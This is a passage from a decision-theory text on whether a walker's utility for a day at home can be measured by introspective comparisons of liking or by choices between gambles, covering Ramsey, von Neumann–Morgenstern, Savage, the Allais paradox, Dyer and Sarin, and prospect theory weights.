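If people could judge that one day was twice as likable as another, their judgments would form a ratio scale, which is more than the averaging rule needs. Experiments on the senses give a reason to doubt that people who answer "twice as likable" are really judging a ratio.

In 1961 the psychologist Warren Torgerson argued that people perceive only one relation between two sensations, and report it as a ratio or a difference depending on which the experimenter asks for. Michael Birnbaum and others later tested this with sounds, weights and shades of grey. They asked people both how many times as great one sensation was as another and how much greater it was.

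Ranking pairs by their ratios can give a different order from ranking them by their differences. Suppose four sounds have a loudness of 1, 2, 4 and 6. The ratio between the first two is 2, which is larger than the ratio of 1.5 between the last two. But the difference between the first two is 1, which is smaller than the difference of 2 between the last two. Someone who could judge both ratios and differences would therefore order these two pairs differently depending on which they were asked to judge. Birnbaum and his colleagues found that people generally kept the pairs in the same order for both questions.

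Suppose the walker, when asked for ratios, says that a day at home is twice as likable as a wet hike, and a dry hike twice as likable as a day at home. When asked for differences, she says that the gap between a wet hike and a day at home is the same as the gap between a day at home and a dry hike.

| | Wet hike | Home | Dry hike | Hike with a 0.4 chance of dry weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio answers taken literally | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.2 |
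| Difference answers taken literally | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.8 |

Her ratio answers imply that she should go, since the hike's expected value of 2.2 is more than the 2 she gives a day at home, but her difference answers imply that she should stay. At least one set must be wrong, because the scale of 1, 2 and 4 makes the upper gap twice the lower one, while the scale of 1, 2 and 3 makes a dry hike only one and a half times as likable as home.

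We can't tell from the order of the pairs which set to believe, since either scale could produce it. Birnbaum's work with Barbara Mellers is more helpful. They asked people to compare how far east or west American cities are. Saying that one city is twice as far east as another makes no sense until someone has chosen a starting line, and people's answers suggested that they were subtracting whether they were asked for ratios or differences. But distances have a natural zero, and when people compared the distances between pairs of cities, their ratios and differences put some pairs of distances in a different order, as true ratios and differences should.

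If likings are similar, situations correspond to cities and gaps in liking to the distances between them. The walker should then distrust her feeling that a dry hike is twice as likable as a day at home, but she may well be able to judge that one gap is twice as large as another. This favours Pollock's original proposal, in which people compare gaps, over his later comparison between liking and the length of a line. But judging distances on a familiar map is very different from judging how much better one remembered day was than another.

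### Does feeling only rank things?

Pham, Faraji-Rad and colleagues (2015), in *Affect as an ordinal system of utility assessment*, propose that people who judge things by feeling pay more attention to how they rank, while those who deliberate pay more attention to how much better one is than another. They suggest that feelings evolved to guide choices such as fight or flight, for which an animal only has to know which option is better. They admit they have no direct evidence for this history.

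Three of their six studies were about whether ranking or rating seems more suitable. In the first, 539 people considered evaluating faces, dishes or products. They could rank them on an emotional quality, such as attractiveness, and rate them on a different quality, such as intelligence, or do the reverse. Between 55% and 60% preferred to rank on the emotional quality, while 28% to 40% preferred the reverse. In the second, 92 people both ranked and rated a set of faces. Ranking seemed the better method to 59.5% of those judging attractiveness but 36.4% of those judging intelligence.

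In the third study, 99 students evaluated pictures of pastries. Some of the students did this in a room that smelled of fresh baking, which was meant to engage their feelings. The smell raised students' confidence in their rankings from 4.97 to 5.75 on a seven-point scale, but not their confidence in their ratings.

These results show which method people find more natural. Someone may prefer to rank faces by attractiveness because she finds it awkward to give a stranger 3 out of 10, even if she has a clear sense of how much more attractive one face is than another.

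The other three studies measured how people actually evaluated things. In one, 130 students rated 12 people from photographs, either as possible dates or as possible partners for a class project. In the other two, people first judged pictures on emotional or unemotional qualities, to prompt a matching frame of mind. They then either said how much they would pay for a set of DVDs or imagined winning $25 on a coin toss and rated their excitement from 1 to 7. The table gives the main results for only those people who had not just practised ranking or rating.

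| What the researchers measured | Judging by feeling | Judging by thought |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the order in which students rated the photographs and their own ranking | 0.14 | −0.05 |
| Photographs correctly put back in order, out of 3 | 2.03 | 1.62 |
| Price for 5 DVDs | $24.16 | $24.91 |
| Price for 10 DVDs | $37.45 | $58.79 |
| Excitement at winning $25 instead of $15 | 6.68 | 6.32 |
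| Excitement at winning $25 instead of $50 | 4.84 | 5.15 |

People who had just ranked pictures offered about $14 more for ten DVDs than for five, while people who had just rated pictures offered about $21 more. In both groups, it no longer mattered much whether people had been judging by feeling or by thought. Pham and colleagues take this as evidence that people who rely on feeling are less sensitive to quantity because they focus on order.

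The insensitivity to number in the DVD study doesn't necessarily show insensitivity to differences in liking. Ten films may not give anyone twice the pleasure of five, so someone who reported her pleasure accurately might offer much less than twice as much for them. The people judging by thought offered more than twice as much for ten films as for five, which is hard to explain by saying they measured their enjoyment better.

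The coin toss raises a different problem for the averaging rule. If winning $25 is more exciting when the alternative was $15 than when it was $50, the likability of an outcome depends on what else might have happened. Likewise, the walker may enjoy a dry hike more if she expected rain. Pollock's theory can accommodate this, since she can treat "a dry hike after a bad forecast" as a separate outcome, but then she can't use the same number for a dry hike in every plan.

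Pham and colleagues claim only that feeling is more sensitive to order than thought is, not that people who rely on feeling have no sense of amount. They acknowledge that the tasks were hypothetical and that the effects in the last two studies were small, although they mention finding a similar pattern at a real speed-dating event. They also did not ask anyone to compare two differences in liking. Their results give the walker a reason to trust her feelings more when she ranks her days than when she judges how much more she likes one than another.

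### Remembering how a day felt

Pollock's comparisons are between situations a person has been in, so they depend on memory as well as feeling. In 1993 Daniel Kahneman, Barbara Fredrickson and two colleagues published an experiment in which 32 people held a hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for a minute. On another trial they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When they had to choose one trial to repeat, 22 chose the longer one.

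The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one, plus some more. But it ended less painfully, and people tend to judge a past experience by its peak and its end. Kahneman and Donald Redelmeier found a similar pattern among patients who had a colonoscopy. The procedures lasted from 4 minutes to over an hour, but their length had almost no connection with how bad patients later said the experience was.

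This could easily distort a comparison of gaps. Suppose the walker's liking is 4 throughout four hours at home and 0 throughout a four-hour wet hike. On a dry hike it is 3, 9, 3 and 8 in successive hours, because she likes the ridge and the café at the end but not the long climbs through the woods.

| | Average over the four hours | Average of peak and end |
|---|---|---|
| Wet hike | 0 | 0 |
| Home | 4 | 4 |
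| Dry hike | 5.75 | 8.5 |

If she remembers each outing by its peak and end, the dry hike will seem better than staying home by slightly more than the wet hike seems worse. With an even chance of rain, she will go. By her hour-by-hour feelings, the dry hike is only 1.75 better than staying home and the wet hike is 4 worse, so she should stay home.

The distortion is greatest for uneven days like this one. Balca Alaybek and colleagues combined the results of many studies in 2022 and found that the average of the peak and the end predicted people's later evaluations well, but about equally well as a plain average over the whole experience. In an ordinary day the two averages may be close. The length of an experience had almost no effect on later evaluations, which matters more to Pollock because he adds up liking over time. Someone who remembers a one-hour concert and a three-hour concert as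 equally good may forget that the second gave her three times as much liking in total.

She can avoid part of the problem by comparing moments instead of whole days. A moment of standing on the ridge has a single degree of liking, with no peak or end to distort her judgment. To say how likable the whole hike was, she would still have to work out how long each such moment lasted.

### Amounts or tallies?

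Even if people's comparisons of gaps were perfectly consistent, they might not be comparing amounts of liking. Kornienko (2013), in *Nature's Measuring Tape*, shows how someone could arrive at cardinal values using only two simple abilities. She can tell which of two things is larger, and she can estimate proportions. To evaluate something, she compares it with everything in a reference set, such as the things she can see or remember. Its value is the proportion of these comparisons that it wins. If ties are equally likely to go either way, then:

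value = (number of smaller items + half the number of equal items) / (number of items in the set)

One of Kornienko's examples is a set of ten items with sizes 10, 11, 12, 12, 18, 18, 18, 18, 19 and 20. An item of size 12 is larger than two others and ties with two, counting itself, so its value is 0.3. An item of size 18 has a value of 0.6, and one of size 19 has a value of 0.85. Going from 12 to 18 adds 0.3, and going from 18 to 19 adds 0.25. The second step is a sixth of the size of the first but adds almost as much value, because four of the ten items have a size of 18.

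The same thing can have different values in different surroundings. Kornienko imagines Robinson Crusoe with a coconut three inches in radius. On an island where most coconuts are about two inches, it is larger than most of those he compares it with, but on an island where most are about five inches, it is smaller. Crusoe might trade a banana for the coconut on the first island and trade the coconut for the same banana on the second.

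Suppose the walker compares her remembered days in this way, and likes the dry hike most and the wet hike least. If 40% of her other days fall between the wet hike and a day at home, and 60% between a day at home and the dry hike, the gap between home and the dry hike will seem larger. After a winter of dull weekends, most of her remembered days may be slightly worse than a day at home. The gap between the wet hike and home will then seem larger, even if she likes all three exactly as much as before.

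Her comparisons at any one time could satisfy all the conditions for a cardinal scale. They would never form a cycle, and adjacent gaps would add up, because each gap is a share of her remembered days. So meeting these conditions doesn't prove that a person is sensing how much she likes things. A better test would be to have her recall a different set of days before she compares the same two gaps again. If her judgement changes, she is probably relying at least partly on a tally.

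Such tallies would also be a poor replacement for Pollock's measure. When ties are broken fairly, the average value of the items in a set is always one half. If the walker compared each day only with other days of the same year, a year of excellent days would have the same average as a year of miserable ones. To recognise the better year, she would have to keep days from both in mind. Kornienko allows for this, and shows that someone with a long memory could have values that no longer depend on her present surroundings.

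If pleasantness is an analogue magnitude, as evaluativism holds, there is an amount of it to sense. Carruthers (2023) defends this view in *On Valence*, and part of the support for it comes from learning. When an outcome is more pleasant than a creature expected, the creature raises the value it gives to outcomes of that kind. In the simplest models of learning, the increase is proportional to the difference between the actual and expected pleasantness. A walker who expected 4, got 9 and adjusted by a fifth of the difference would expect 5 next time. She couldn't learn this way from a ranking alone, since "better than expected" doesn't determine how far to adjust.

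A person may still be unable to judge such amounts by introspection. Carruthers argues that valence, the pleasant or unpleasant side of a feeling, need not even be conscious. A person's brain could use differences in value for learning while the person has only a vague impression of them.

Carruthers also reports that largely separate brain networks process pleasant and unpleasant feelings. He concludes that the two are distinct magnitudes we can compare, not two halves of a single scale with a midpoint. If so, the gap between a day the walker disliked and a day she liked has two parts, the unpleasantness of the first and the pleasantness of the second. Suppose a wet hike is unpleasant to degree 4, a day at home is pleasant to degree 2, and a dry hike is pleasant to degree 6. If one degree of unpleasantness cancels one degree of pleasantness, the gap from the wet hike to home is 6 and the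 gap from home to the dry hike is 4. If it cancels only half a degree, both gaps are 4.

To compare differences in liking, a person has to know how much pleasure makes up for a given amount of displeasure. She could look for an evening just good enough to make up for a morning in the rain.

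## Measuring utility by choices between gambles

Economists usually find such trade-offs by asking what risks a person would take. They would ask the walker how likely dry weather must be before she would give up a day at home for a hike. She only has to say which of two options she would rather have, not how much more she likes one outcome than another.

The method answers the ordinalists, economists who thought utility could only rank things. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an introduction to decision theory, explains that their view would leave the expected-value rule with nothing to average. In 1926 Frank Ramsey pointed out that a person's choices under uncertainty reveal more about her utilities than their order. The mathematician John von Neumann rediscovered the idea, and he and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version in 1944.

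### The standard gamble

The simplest procedure has four steps:

1. Take the best and worst outcomes, here a dry hike and a wet one, and give them utilities of 10 and 0.
2. Offer the walker a choice between a day at home for certain and a gamble that gives her a dry hike with probability p and a wet hike otherwise.
3. Vary p until she is indifferent between the two.
4. Give the day at home a utility of 10p.

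Suppose she would go if a forecast she trusted gave a 90% chance of dry weather, would stay at home if it gave 60%, and wouldn't mind either way at 80%. Staying at home then has a utility of 8, because 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

Sums of money are a poor substitute for utilities, although asking what she would pay for each kind of day would be easier than using gambles. Wedgwood points out that if rational people always preferred the option with the higher expected sum of money, none of them would pay more for insurance than its expected payout, and insurers could not stay in business. The standard gamble infers a person's utility for money, or for anything else, from her choices, without assuming that utility rises in proportion to the amount.

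In an early experiment at Harvard, Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee offered people bets in which they could lose 5 cents or win a larger sum, such as 25 cents. People don't always give the same answer to the same bet, so the experimenters treated the odds at which a person accepted half the time as the point of indifference.

### The axioms and the scale

Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that this procedure gives consistent results if the agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms. Textbooks usually reduce these to three. Let A, B and C be gambles, counting a guaranteed outcome as a gamble too, and let pA + (1 − p)C be the gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. "A ≽ B" means that the agent likes A at least as much as B, "A ≻ B" that she prefers A to B, and "A ~ B" that she is indifferent between them.

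| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | She can compare any two gambles, and her preferences are transitive. | A ≽ B or B ≽ A; if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C |
| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. | If A ≻ B ≻ C, then B ~ pA + (1 − p)C for some p between 0 and 1 |
| Independence | Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't change which she prefers. | A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for any C and any p above 0 |

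She must also treat a gamble whose prize is another gamble as a single gamble with the same final chances. In an example from Davidson and colleagues, a drinker has a one in four chance of ale, a one in four chance of gin and a one in two chance of tea. She should treat this the same as a coin toss that gives her either tea or a second toss, between ale and gin.

The continuity axiom guarantees that every outcome between the best and the worst has a break-even chance. The independence axiom implies that a higher chance of the best outcome is always better, so each outcome can have only one break-even chance. Independence also lets us replace any outcome in a plan with an equally good standard gamble.

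To see why this leads to averaging, suppose standard gambles give a concert a utility of 9 and lunch with her sister a utility of 6. A friend proposes an outing that has an even chance of ending at the concert and an even chance of ending at the lunch. The walker can replace the concert with a 90% chance of a dry hike, and the lunch with a 60% chance of one, with a wet hike as the alternative in both cases. The outing is then as good as a dry hike with probability

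½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.75

and a wet hike otherwise. A day at home is as good as an 80% chance of a dry hike, so she should stay at home. The same replacement works for any plan, and its utility is always Σ P(outcome | plan) × u(outcome), where u is utility. The average appears because each utility is really a chance of the best outcome, and chances combine in this way.

### What the theorem establishes

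According to the theorem, if an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, there is a utility scale u on which she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Any other scale with this property has the form xu + y, where x is positive, so the scale is cardinal.

She may not work out averages, and other rules fit her choices equally well. If we set the dry hike at 1 and the wet hike at 0, home is at 0.8. We could square every utility, which would put home at 0.64, and describe her as ranking gambles by the average of the square roots of the new numbers. This would predict the same preferences. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether utility measures how much she likes an outcome.

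Wedgwood divides the relevant axioms into two kinds. Coherence axioms, such as transitivity and independence, hold for anyone who always prefers the higher expected utility. Structure axioms require a person to have preferences between all the gambles in a rich enough set, and she could violate these axioms and still maximise expected utility. For example, the walker may have no preference at all between certain gambles involving opera and hang-gliding. If utility is only a redescription of her preferences, this gap means she has no single utility function, but if the strength of her preferences is a real fact about her mind, she may have one that the theorem can't reveal.

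### Should an agent obey the axioms?

The usual argument for transitivity is that someone who violates it can lose money for nothing. Davidson and colleagues describe a Mr S., who can be a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because the higher rank matters more to him than an extra $500. But he prefers assistant to full, because an extra $1,000 matters more to him than the higher rank. If he starts as an assistant professor, his head of department can charge him $25 to become an associate, then $25 to become a full professor, then $25 to become an assistant again. He ends up in the job he started with, $75 poorer.

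The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this kind of argument to Ramsey and notes that it needs some assumptions about money. Mr S. must be willing to pay something for every swap, however much he has already paid. He might well see what is happening and refuse the third offer. But that doesn't tell him which job to take, since whichever of the three he picks, he prefers one of the others.

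Davidson and colleagues extend the argument to gambles. Suppose someone ranks four outings from best to worst: the sea, the lake, the park, the shops. She is indifferent between the lake and an even chance of the sea or the park, and between the park and an even chance of the lake or the shops. On a scale that puts the sea at 1 and the shops at 0, the lake must be at ⅔ and the park at ⅓. But she also considers the lake exactly as good as a 60% chance of the sea, with the shops otherwise. If the chance of the sea were 62.5%, she would prefer the gamble to the lake because the chance is above 60%, but also prefer the lake to the gamble because the chance is below ⅔.

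This shows that her three answers can't all guide her choice, provided that the first two really commit her to ⅔. We got that figure by replacing the park inside one gamble with an equally good gamble, a step that relies on independence. The example therefore illustrates what independence requires, but it won't persuade someone who doubts the axiom.

One reason to doubt the independence axiom is that people sometimes care about the risk itself. Davidson and colleagues describe a Mr A., who is dining with a friend. He would rather pay the bill than let his friend pay, but he would much rather toss a coin for it than do either. Under the axioms, a coin toss between two outcomes can't be better than both. We could reply that "paying after losing a toss" is a different outcome from "paying", and that he likes it more. This saves the axioms, but if we may redescribe outcomes whenever a preference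 looks odd, no pattern of choice will ever violate independence, and a utility measured in one gamble may not apply in the next.

### Ramsey's even-chance bets

The standard gamble also assumes that the person accepts the stated probabilities. Davidson and colleagues give the example of a Mr C., who is indifferent to a bet that wins him 25 cents if he draws a spade from an ordinary pack of cards and loses him 5 cents if he doesn't. If he thinks the chance of a spade is one in four, winning 25 cents must matter three times as much to him as losing 5. But winning must matter five times as much if he thinks spades are unlucky for him and puts the chance at one in six. His indifference to the bet is not enough to tell us which is true.

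Ramsey's method avoids this problem by starting with a single probability, one half, that we can identify without knowing any utilities. It uses a proposition that the person doesn't care about for its own sake, which Ramsey called an ethically neutral proposition. "This coin will land heads" is usually ethically neutral, but "my team will win" is not for a fan. To test whether she believes the proposition to degree one half, we offer her two gambles on it, with two prizes, one of which she prefers. The first gamble gives her the preferred prize if the proposition is true and the other prize if it is false, and the second swaps the prizes. If she is indifferent between the gambles, she believes the proposition to degree one half.

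Ramsey could then define equal differences in value. Suppose she is indifferent between these two bets on the coin:

- a if heads, d if tails
- b if heads, c if tails

Their expected utilities are then equal. MacBride and Marion (2023), in *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, show that this holds exactly when

u(a) − u(b) = u(c) − u(d)

This has the same form as the comparisons in Pollock's proposal, but Pollock's agent first judges the gaps by introspection and can then choose between the bets, whereas Ramsey uses the choice between the bets to define which gaps are equal. Someone who distrusts introspection can therefore build the same kind of scale from choices alone. If the walker finds a day at home exactly as good as a coin toss between a dry hike and lunch with her sister, home is halfway between the other two, as it is when its utility is 8 and theirs are 10 and 6.

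Once we have the utilities, we can use them to measure her other degrees of belief. If she is indifferent between staying at home this Saturday and going on a hike, her degree of belief that it will be dry is

(u(home) − u(wet hike)) / (u(dry hike) − u(wet hike)) = (8 − 0) / (10 − 0) = 0.8

This formula gives the chance at which hiking and staying at home have equal expected value, but now we know that they are equal and want to find the chance. The same method works for Mr C. If we learn from coin tosses that winning 25 cents matters five times as much to him as losing 5 cents, he must think his chance of drawing a spade is one in six.

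Davidson and Suppes later ran experiments on Ramsey's plan with the psychologist Sidney Siegel. Some people favor heads or tails, so the researchers used a die with one nonsense syllable on three faces and a different one on the other three.

### Savage's acts

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage derived both utilities and probabilities from preferences without first looking for a proposition that the agent believes to degree one half. In his theory, an act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. Going for a hike, for example, assigns a dry hike to dry weather and a wet hike to rain. If the walker prefers a bet that wins her a prize if Saturday is dry to one that wins her the same prize if it is wet, she thinks dry weather is more probable. Her preferences among such bets rank events by probability. We can turn this ranking into numerical probabilities by comparing bets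 on many finely divided events, such as the possible results of a long series of coin tosses. We can then find her utilities much as von Neumann and Morgenstern did.

If her preferences satisfy all of Savage's axioms, they determine a single probability function and a utility function in which only the unit and zero are arbitrary. But she must have preferences between a huge range of acts, including some that could never be available. For example, because any outcome can be paired with any state, one act gives her a dry hike if it rains.

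Savage's counterpart to independence is the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same outcome in some states, the choice between them should depend only on the states in which they differ. If the walker will cancel her hike in case of rain, what she would do at home instead shouldn't affect whether she takes a sun hat or a camera.

### The Allais choices

Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in which many people break this rule. Savage discussed a version in dollars and explained it with a lottery of 100 numbered tickets, one of which will be drawn:

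| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, because it makes them rich for certain. They also prefer gamble 4 to gamble 3, because the chances of winning are nearly the same, 10% and 11%, and the prize is five times as large. But if $0 has a utility of 0, the first preference requires

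u($500,000) > 0.10 × u($2,500,000) + 0.89 × u($500,000)

which simplifies to 0.11 × u($500,000) > 0.10 × u($2,500,000). The second preference requires 0.10 × u($2,500,000) > 0.11 × u($500,000). No utilities satisfy both. In the table, gambles 1 and 2 differ only on the first 11 tickets, and on those tickets they are identical to gambles 3 and 4.

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found the same pattern with smaller sums in 1979. Of 72 people, 82% preferred 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. But 83% preferred a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400. In 2020 Kai Ruggeri and an international team repeated that study's questions, including this pair, with 4,098 people in 19 countries. They replicated the original results for 94% of the questions, though some effects were weaker.

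In a 2022 review of 81 experiments, Pavlo Blavatskyy, Andreas Ortmann and Valentyn Panchenko called this pattern fragile. They found that it was likely to appear when the prizes were large and hypothetical and the middle prize was close to the top one. Some other designs tended to reverse it. So people don't simply have a fixed taste for certainty that we could subtract from their answers.

Savage himself had first preferred gambles 1 and 4. After setting out the tickets as in the table, he still preferred gamble 1 to gamble 2, and concluded that he should therefore prefer gamble 3 to gamble 4. He regarded this as correcting an error. But when Slovic and Tversky showed people arguments on both sides in 1974, most of those who had violated the principle continued to do so. Regret may be a good reason for this. Someone who takes gamble 2 and wins nothing will know that she gave up a certain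 fortune, while someone who takes gamble 4 and wins nothing would probably have won nothing with gamble 3 either. We can add this regret to the description of the outcome, as with Mr A.'s coin toss, but then $0 is no longer the same outcome in every gamble.

These violations can affect the walker's scale. She is indifferent between a day at home and an 80% chance of a dry hike, with a wet hike otherwise, which gives home a utility of 8. By independence, she should also be indifferent between a 50% chance of a day at home and a 40% chance of a dry hike, again with a wet hike otherwise. But suppose a 35% chance of a dry hike is enough to match the 50% chance of a day at home. Home then has a utility of 0.35 / 0.5 × 10 = 7. If the chance of dry weather is 0.75, the hike has an expected utility of 7.5, so she should stay at home by the first measurement and go by the second. Researchers can try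 to correct for the way she weights probabilities, but this requires a theory of how she weights them.

### Choosing before measuring

A more basic objection is that we seem to need the agent's choices before we can calculate the utilities that are supposed to guide them. Suppose there is an even chance of rain on Saturday. The walker calculates that a hike is worth 5 and a day at home is worth 8, so she should stay at home. But we assigned home a utility of 8 only because she told us that she wouldn't go unless the chance of dry weather was at least 80%, which already implied that she would stay at home if the chance was 50%.

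Congressman Wright is in a worse position, because he hasn't decided whether to press for his full bill, which has one chance in three of passing, or accept the weakened one. To decide, he needs to know how much more he values one result than another, but the von Neumann–Morgenstern method infers this from choices like the one he faces. If he prefers the weakened bill, we may conclude that the gap in value between it and defeat is more than half the gap between it and the full bill, but we can't conclude anything until he has a preference.

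He could start with easier choices. He may be sure that he would press for the full bill if it had nine chances in ten of passing, and sure that he wouldn't if it had one in ten. By narrowing the range, he might find that he begins to hesitate at about six in ten. One chance in three is well below that, so he should accept the weakened bill. If he had begun to hesitate at about one in three, this wouldn't have helped him decide, but the two options would have been so close in value that he would lose little by choosing wrongly.

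Simple gambles are even more useful when a plan has many outcomes. Suppose the walker is considering a trip with a 35% chance of a dry hike, a 25% chance of the concert, a 20% chance of lunch with her sister and a 20% chance of a wet hike. She might find it hard to compare this trip directly with staying at home, but she can use the utilities she already has to calculate that the trip is worth 3.5 + 2.25 + 1.2 + 0 = 6.95, less than the 8 for staying at home. If her plans could lead to 20 different outcomes, 18 standard gambles would be enough to evaluate every possible plan. She can work out how she ranks all other gambles from a single break-even chance for each outcome.

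This is a good answer to the charge of circularity, but it relies on independence. If she still feels drawn to the trip, she has to decide whether to trust that feeling or the calculation. Savage trusted the calculation. I would not call her irrational for checking her simple answers first, since an error in any of them would affect every plan with that outcome.

 The theory is then a way of finding conflicts between her preferences, and it leaves her to resolve them.

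Many decision theorists would reply instead that the theory only describes an agent's preferences, or requires them to be consistent. *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, reports an argument that this gives the theory too little authority, because it can't restrict choice in novel situations. Suppose someone offers the walker her first kayaking trip. If utility only measures her preferences, kayaking has no utility for her until she has a preference about it. Whatever she first chooses will be consistent with her other preferences, and only later choices about kayaking can conflict with it.

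Consistent preferences are also not enough for Pollock's agent, which is supposed to work out its preferences between plans from how much it likes their outcomes. Pollock accepts that the results of Ramsey and Savage bear on whether a cardinal measure exists, but says they show nothing directly about how people reason, including whether people derive such a measure from their preferences and then use it to decide. The theorems would also apply to someone who chose entirely by habit, as long as her habits satisfied the axioms.

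He later found a more modest use for gambles. People start with a rough, non-numerical feel for value, and he suggests that preferences between lotteries might make it more precise, somewhat as rulers improve on judging length by eye. He leaves the details open, but the walker's choice shows how this might work. She may feel that staying at home is closer in value to a dry hike than to a wet one, but be able to place it only between 6 and 9. If she would clearly stay at home when the chance of dry weather was 75% and clearly go when it was 85%, she can narrow the range to between 7.5 and 8.5. This account isn't circular, because her feel for the value of the three outcomes comes first and helps her answer the questions about gambles.

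The result would still be only as good as that feel. Pollock says that comparing our confidence in something with a game of chance gives a number for our estimate of its probability, which may differ from the true probability. Similarly, a utility of 8 would reflect how much the walker expects to like a day at home, and she may be wrong about that. It would also reflect any dislike she has of taking risks.

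## Whether the two scales agree, and which one to average

A day at home now has two values, both on scales where a wet hike is 0 and a dry hike is 10. The walker placed it between 5 and 6.25 by comparing differences in liking, so 6 is a fair estimate. Her choices between gambles put its utility at 8, because she was indifferent between staying at home and going on a hike with an 80% chance of dry weather. Suppose both results hold, and the forecast gives a 70% chance of dry weather.

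| Measure | Home | Hike | What she should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences in liking | 6 | 7 | Go |
| Choices between gambles | 8 | 7 | Stay at home |

The two measures lead to opposite choices whenever the chance of dry weather is between 60% and 80%. Converting units can't remove the conflict, because the scales already share a unit and a zero.

### Two quantities called utility

Nineteenth-century economists such as William Stanley Jevons used "utility" for the satisfaction a person gets from something. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used the same word for numbers that represent choices between gambles. According to Moscati and Zappia's *Between Worlds* (2024), Daniel Ellsberg was the first to clarify this second meaning, in a 1954 paper.

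Ellsberg pointed out that two quantities can share a name and both have cardinal scales without being the same quantity. As a simple parallel, squares with sides of 1, 2 and 3 have areas of 1, 4 and 9. Both measures rank the squares in the same order, but the middle square is halfway between the others by side and three-eighths of the way by area. Likewise, staying home could be 60% of the way from a wet hike to a dry one in liking and 80% in utility, even if both measurements are correct.

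The economist John Harsanyi thought the two scales should agree. Dyer and Sarin (1981), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, report his view that preferences between gambles should depend only on how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another, not on a separate attitude to risk. They also report that Ellsberg and others rejected this view because the axioms for strength of preference don't involve risk.

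Sarin's *Strength of Preference and Risky Choice* gives conditions under which gambles do measure strength of preference. The main one is that the importance of an improvement in one state of the world must not depend on what happens in the others. Suppose a coin toss decides the walker's Saturday, and she can improve the heads outcome either from a wet hike to a day at home or from a day at home to a dry hike. If tails means a wet hike, she may care more about the first improvement, since without it she is sure of a wet hike. If tails means a dry hike, she may care more about the second, which would make a dry hike certain. Under Sarin's condition, her ranking of the two improvements can't depend on the tails outcome. Dyer and Sarin note that neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms nor Savage's guarantee this condition.

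### A curve from liking to utility

If the two measures differ, a formula can still connect them. Dyer and Sarin write utility as a function of strength of preference, which for the walker is liking:

u(outcome) = f(L(outcome))

A person is called relatively risk neutral if the graph of f is a straight line, relatively risk averse if it rises steeply at first and then levels off, and relatively risk prone if it gets steeper. "Relatively" means compared with her strength of preference.

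They illustrate this with someone who is indifferent between three oranges for certain and an even chance of eight oranges or none. Economists would usually call him risk averse, because the gamble averages four oranges. But if going from none to three matters as much to him as going from three to eight, then three oranges are halfway up his scale, which is also the average value of the gamble. He may not dislike risk at all, and may just care less about each additional orange.

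Dyer and Sarin separate the two influences with calculus. Let x be the number of oranges, v(x) their value to him and u(x) their utility. Economists measure ordinary risk aversion by −u″/u′, which is how quickly the slope of u falls in proportion to the slope itself. Then:

−u″(x)/u′(x) = −v″(x)/v′(x) + v′(x) × (−f″(v)/f′(v))

The first term on the right is how quickly he tires of oranges, and the second comes from his attitude to risk itself. The two can also cancel out. Suppose someone values money by its square root, so that $0, $50 and $100 are worth 0, about 7.1 and 10 to her, but she always takes the gamble with the highest average payout in dollars. She is then indifferent between $50 and an even chance of $100 or nothing, even though the gamble's average value to her is only 5. Her choices look risk neutral in dollars, but she is risk prone relative to how much she values the money.

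For the walker, f turns 6 into 8 and leaves 0 and 10 where they are. Many curves do this. David Bell and Howard Raiffa argued that a rational person's relative risk aversion should be constant, which gives a curve of the form

f(L) = 10 × (1 − e^(−kL)) / (1 − e^(−10k))

With k at about 0.19, this curve passes through the walker's three points. It also implies that she values an even chance of a dry or a wet hike only as much as an outing she likes at 2.9, although the two hikes average 5. She would give up 2.1 points of average liking to avoid the risk.

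Dyer and Sarin conjecture that a person has the same curve whatever the outcomes are about. In their example, a car buyer can answer questions about gambles on cost but not on appearance. He could find his curve from his answers about cost, then use it to convert his strengths of preference for appearance into utilities. If Dyer and Sarin are right, the walker could measure her curve once, with outings she finds easy to compare.

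Early evidence showed that the two measures often differ. An experiment that compared them in 29 cases found the same function in only three and relative risk aversion in ten. But this kind of analysis assumes that people give an 80% chance a weight of 0.8. If they give it less weight, the curve partly reflects how they treat probabilities.

### When an 80% chance counts as 61%

In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman published a version of prospect theory, their account of how people actually choose under risk. In this theory, people multiply the value of an outcome by a decision weight, which differs from its probability. For gains, they proposed

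w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

and estimated γ at 0.61 from the choices of 25 graduate students. With this value, the weights are:

| Probability | 1% | 10% | 50% | 70% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.91 |

People who fit this function give small chances too much weight and large ones too little. A gamble between a better and a worse outcome is then worth

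w(p) × L(better) + (1 − w(p)) × L(worse)

If the walker gives an 80% chance a weight of 0.61, her indifference implies that home has a utility of 0.61 × 10 = 6.1. This is close to the 6 she found by comparing differences in liking, so her two measurements agree. The earlier figure of 8 came from using 0.8 as her weight instead of 0.61.

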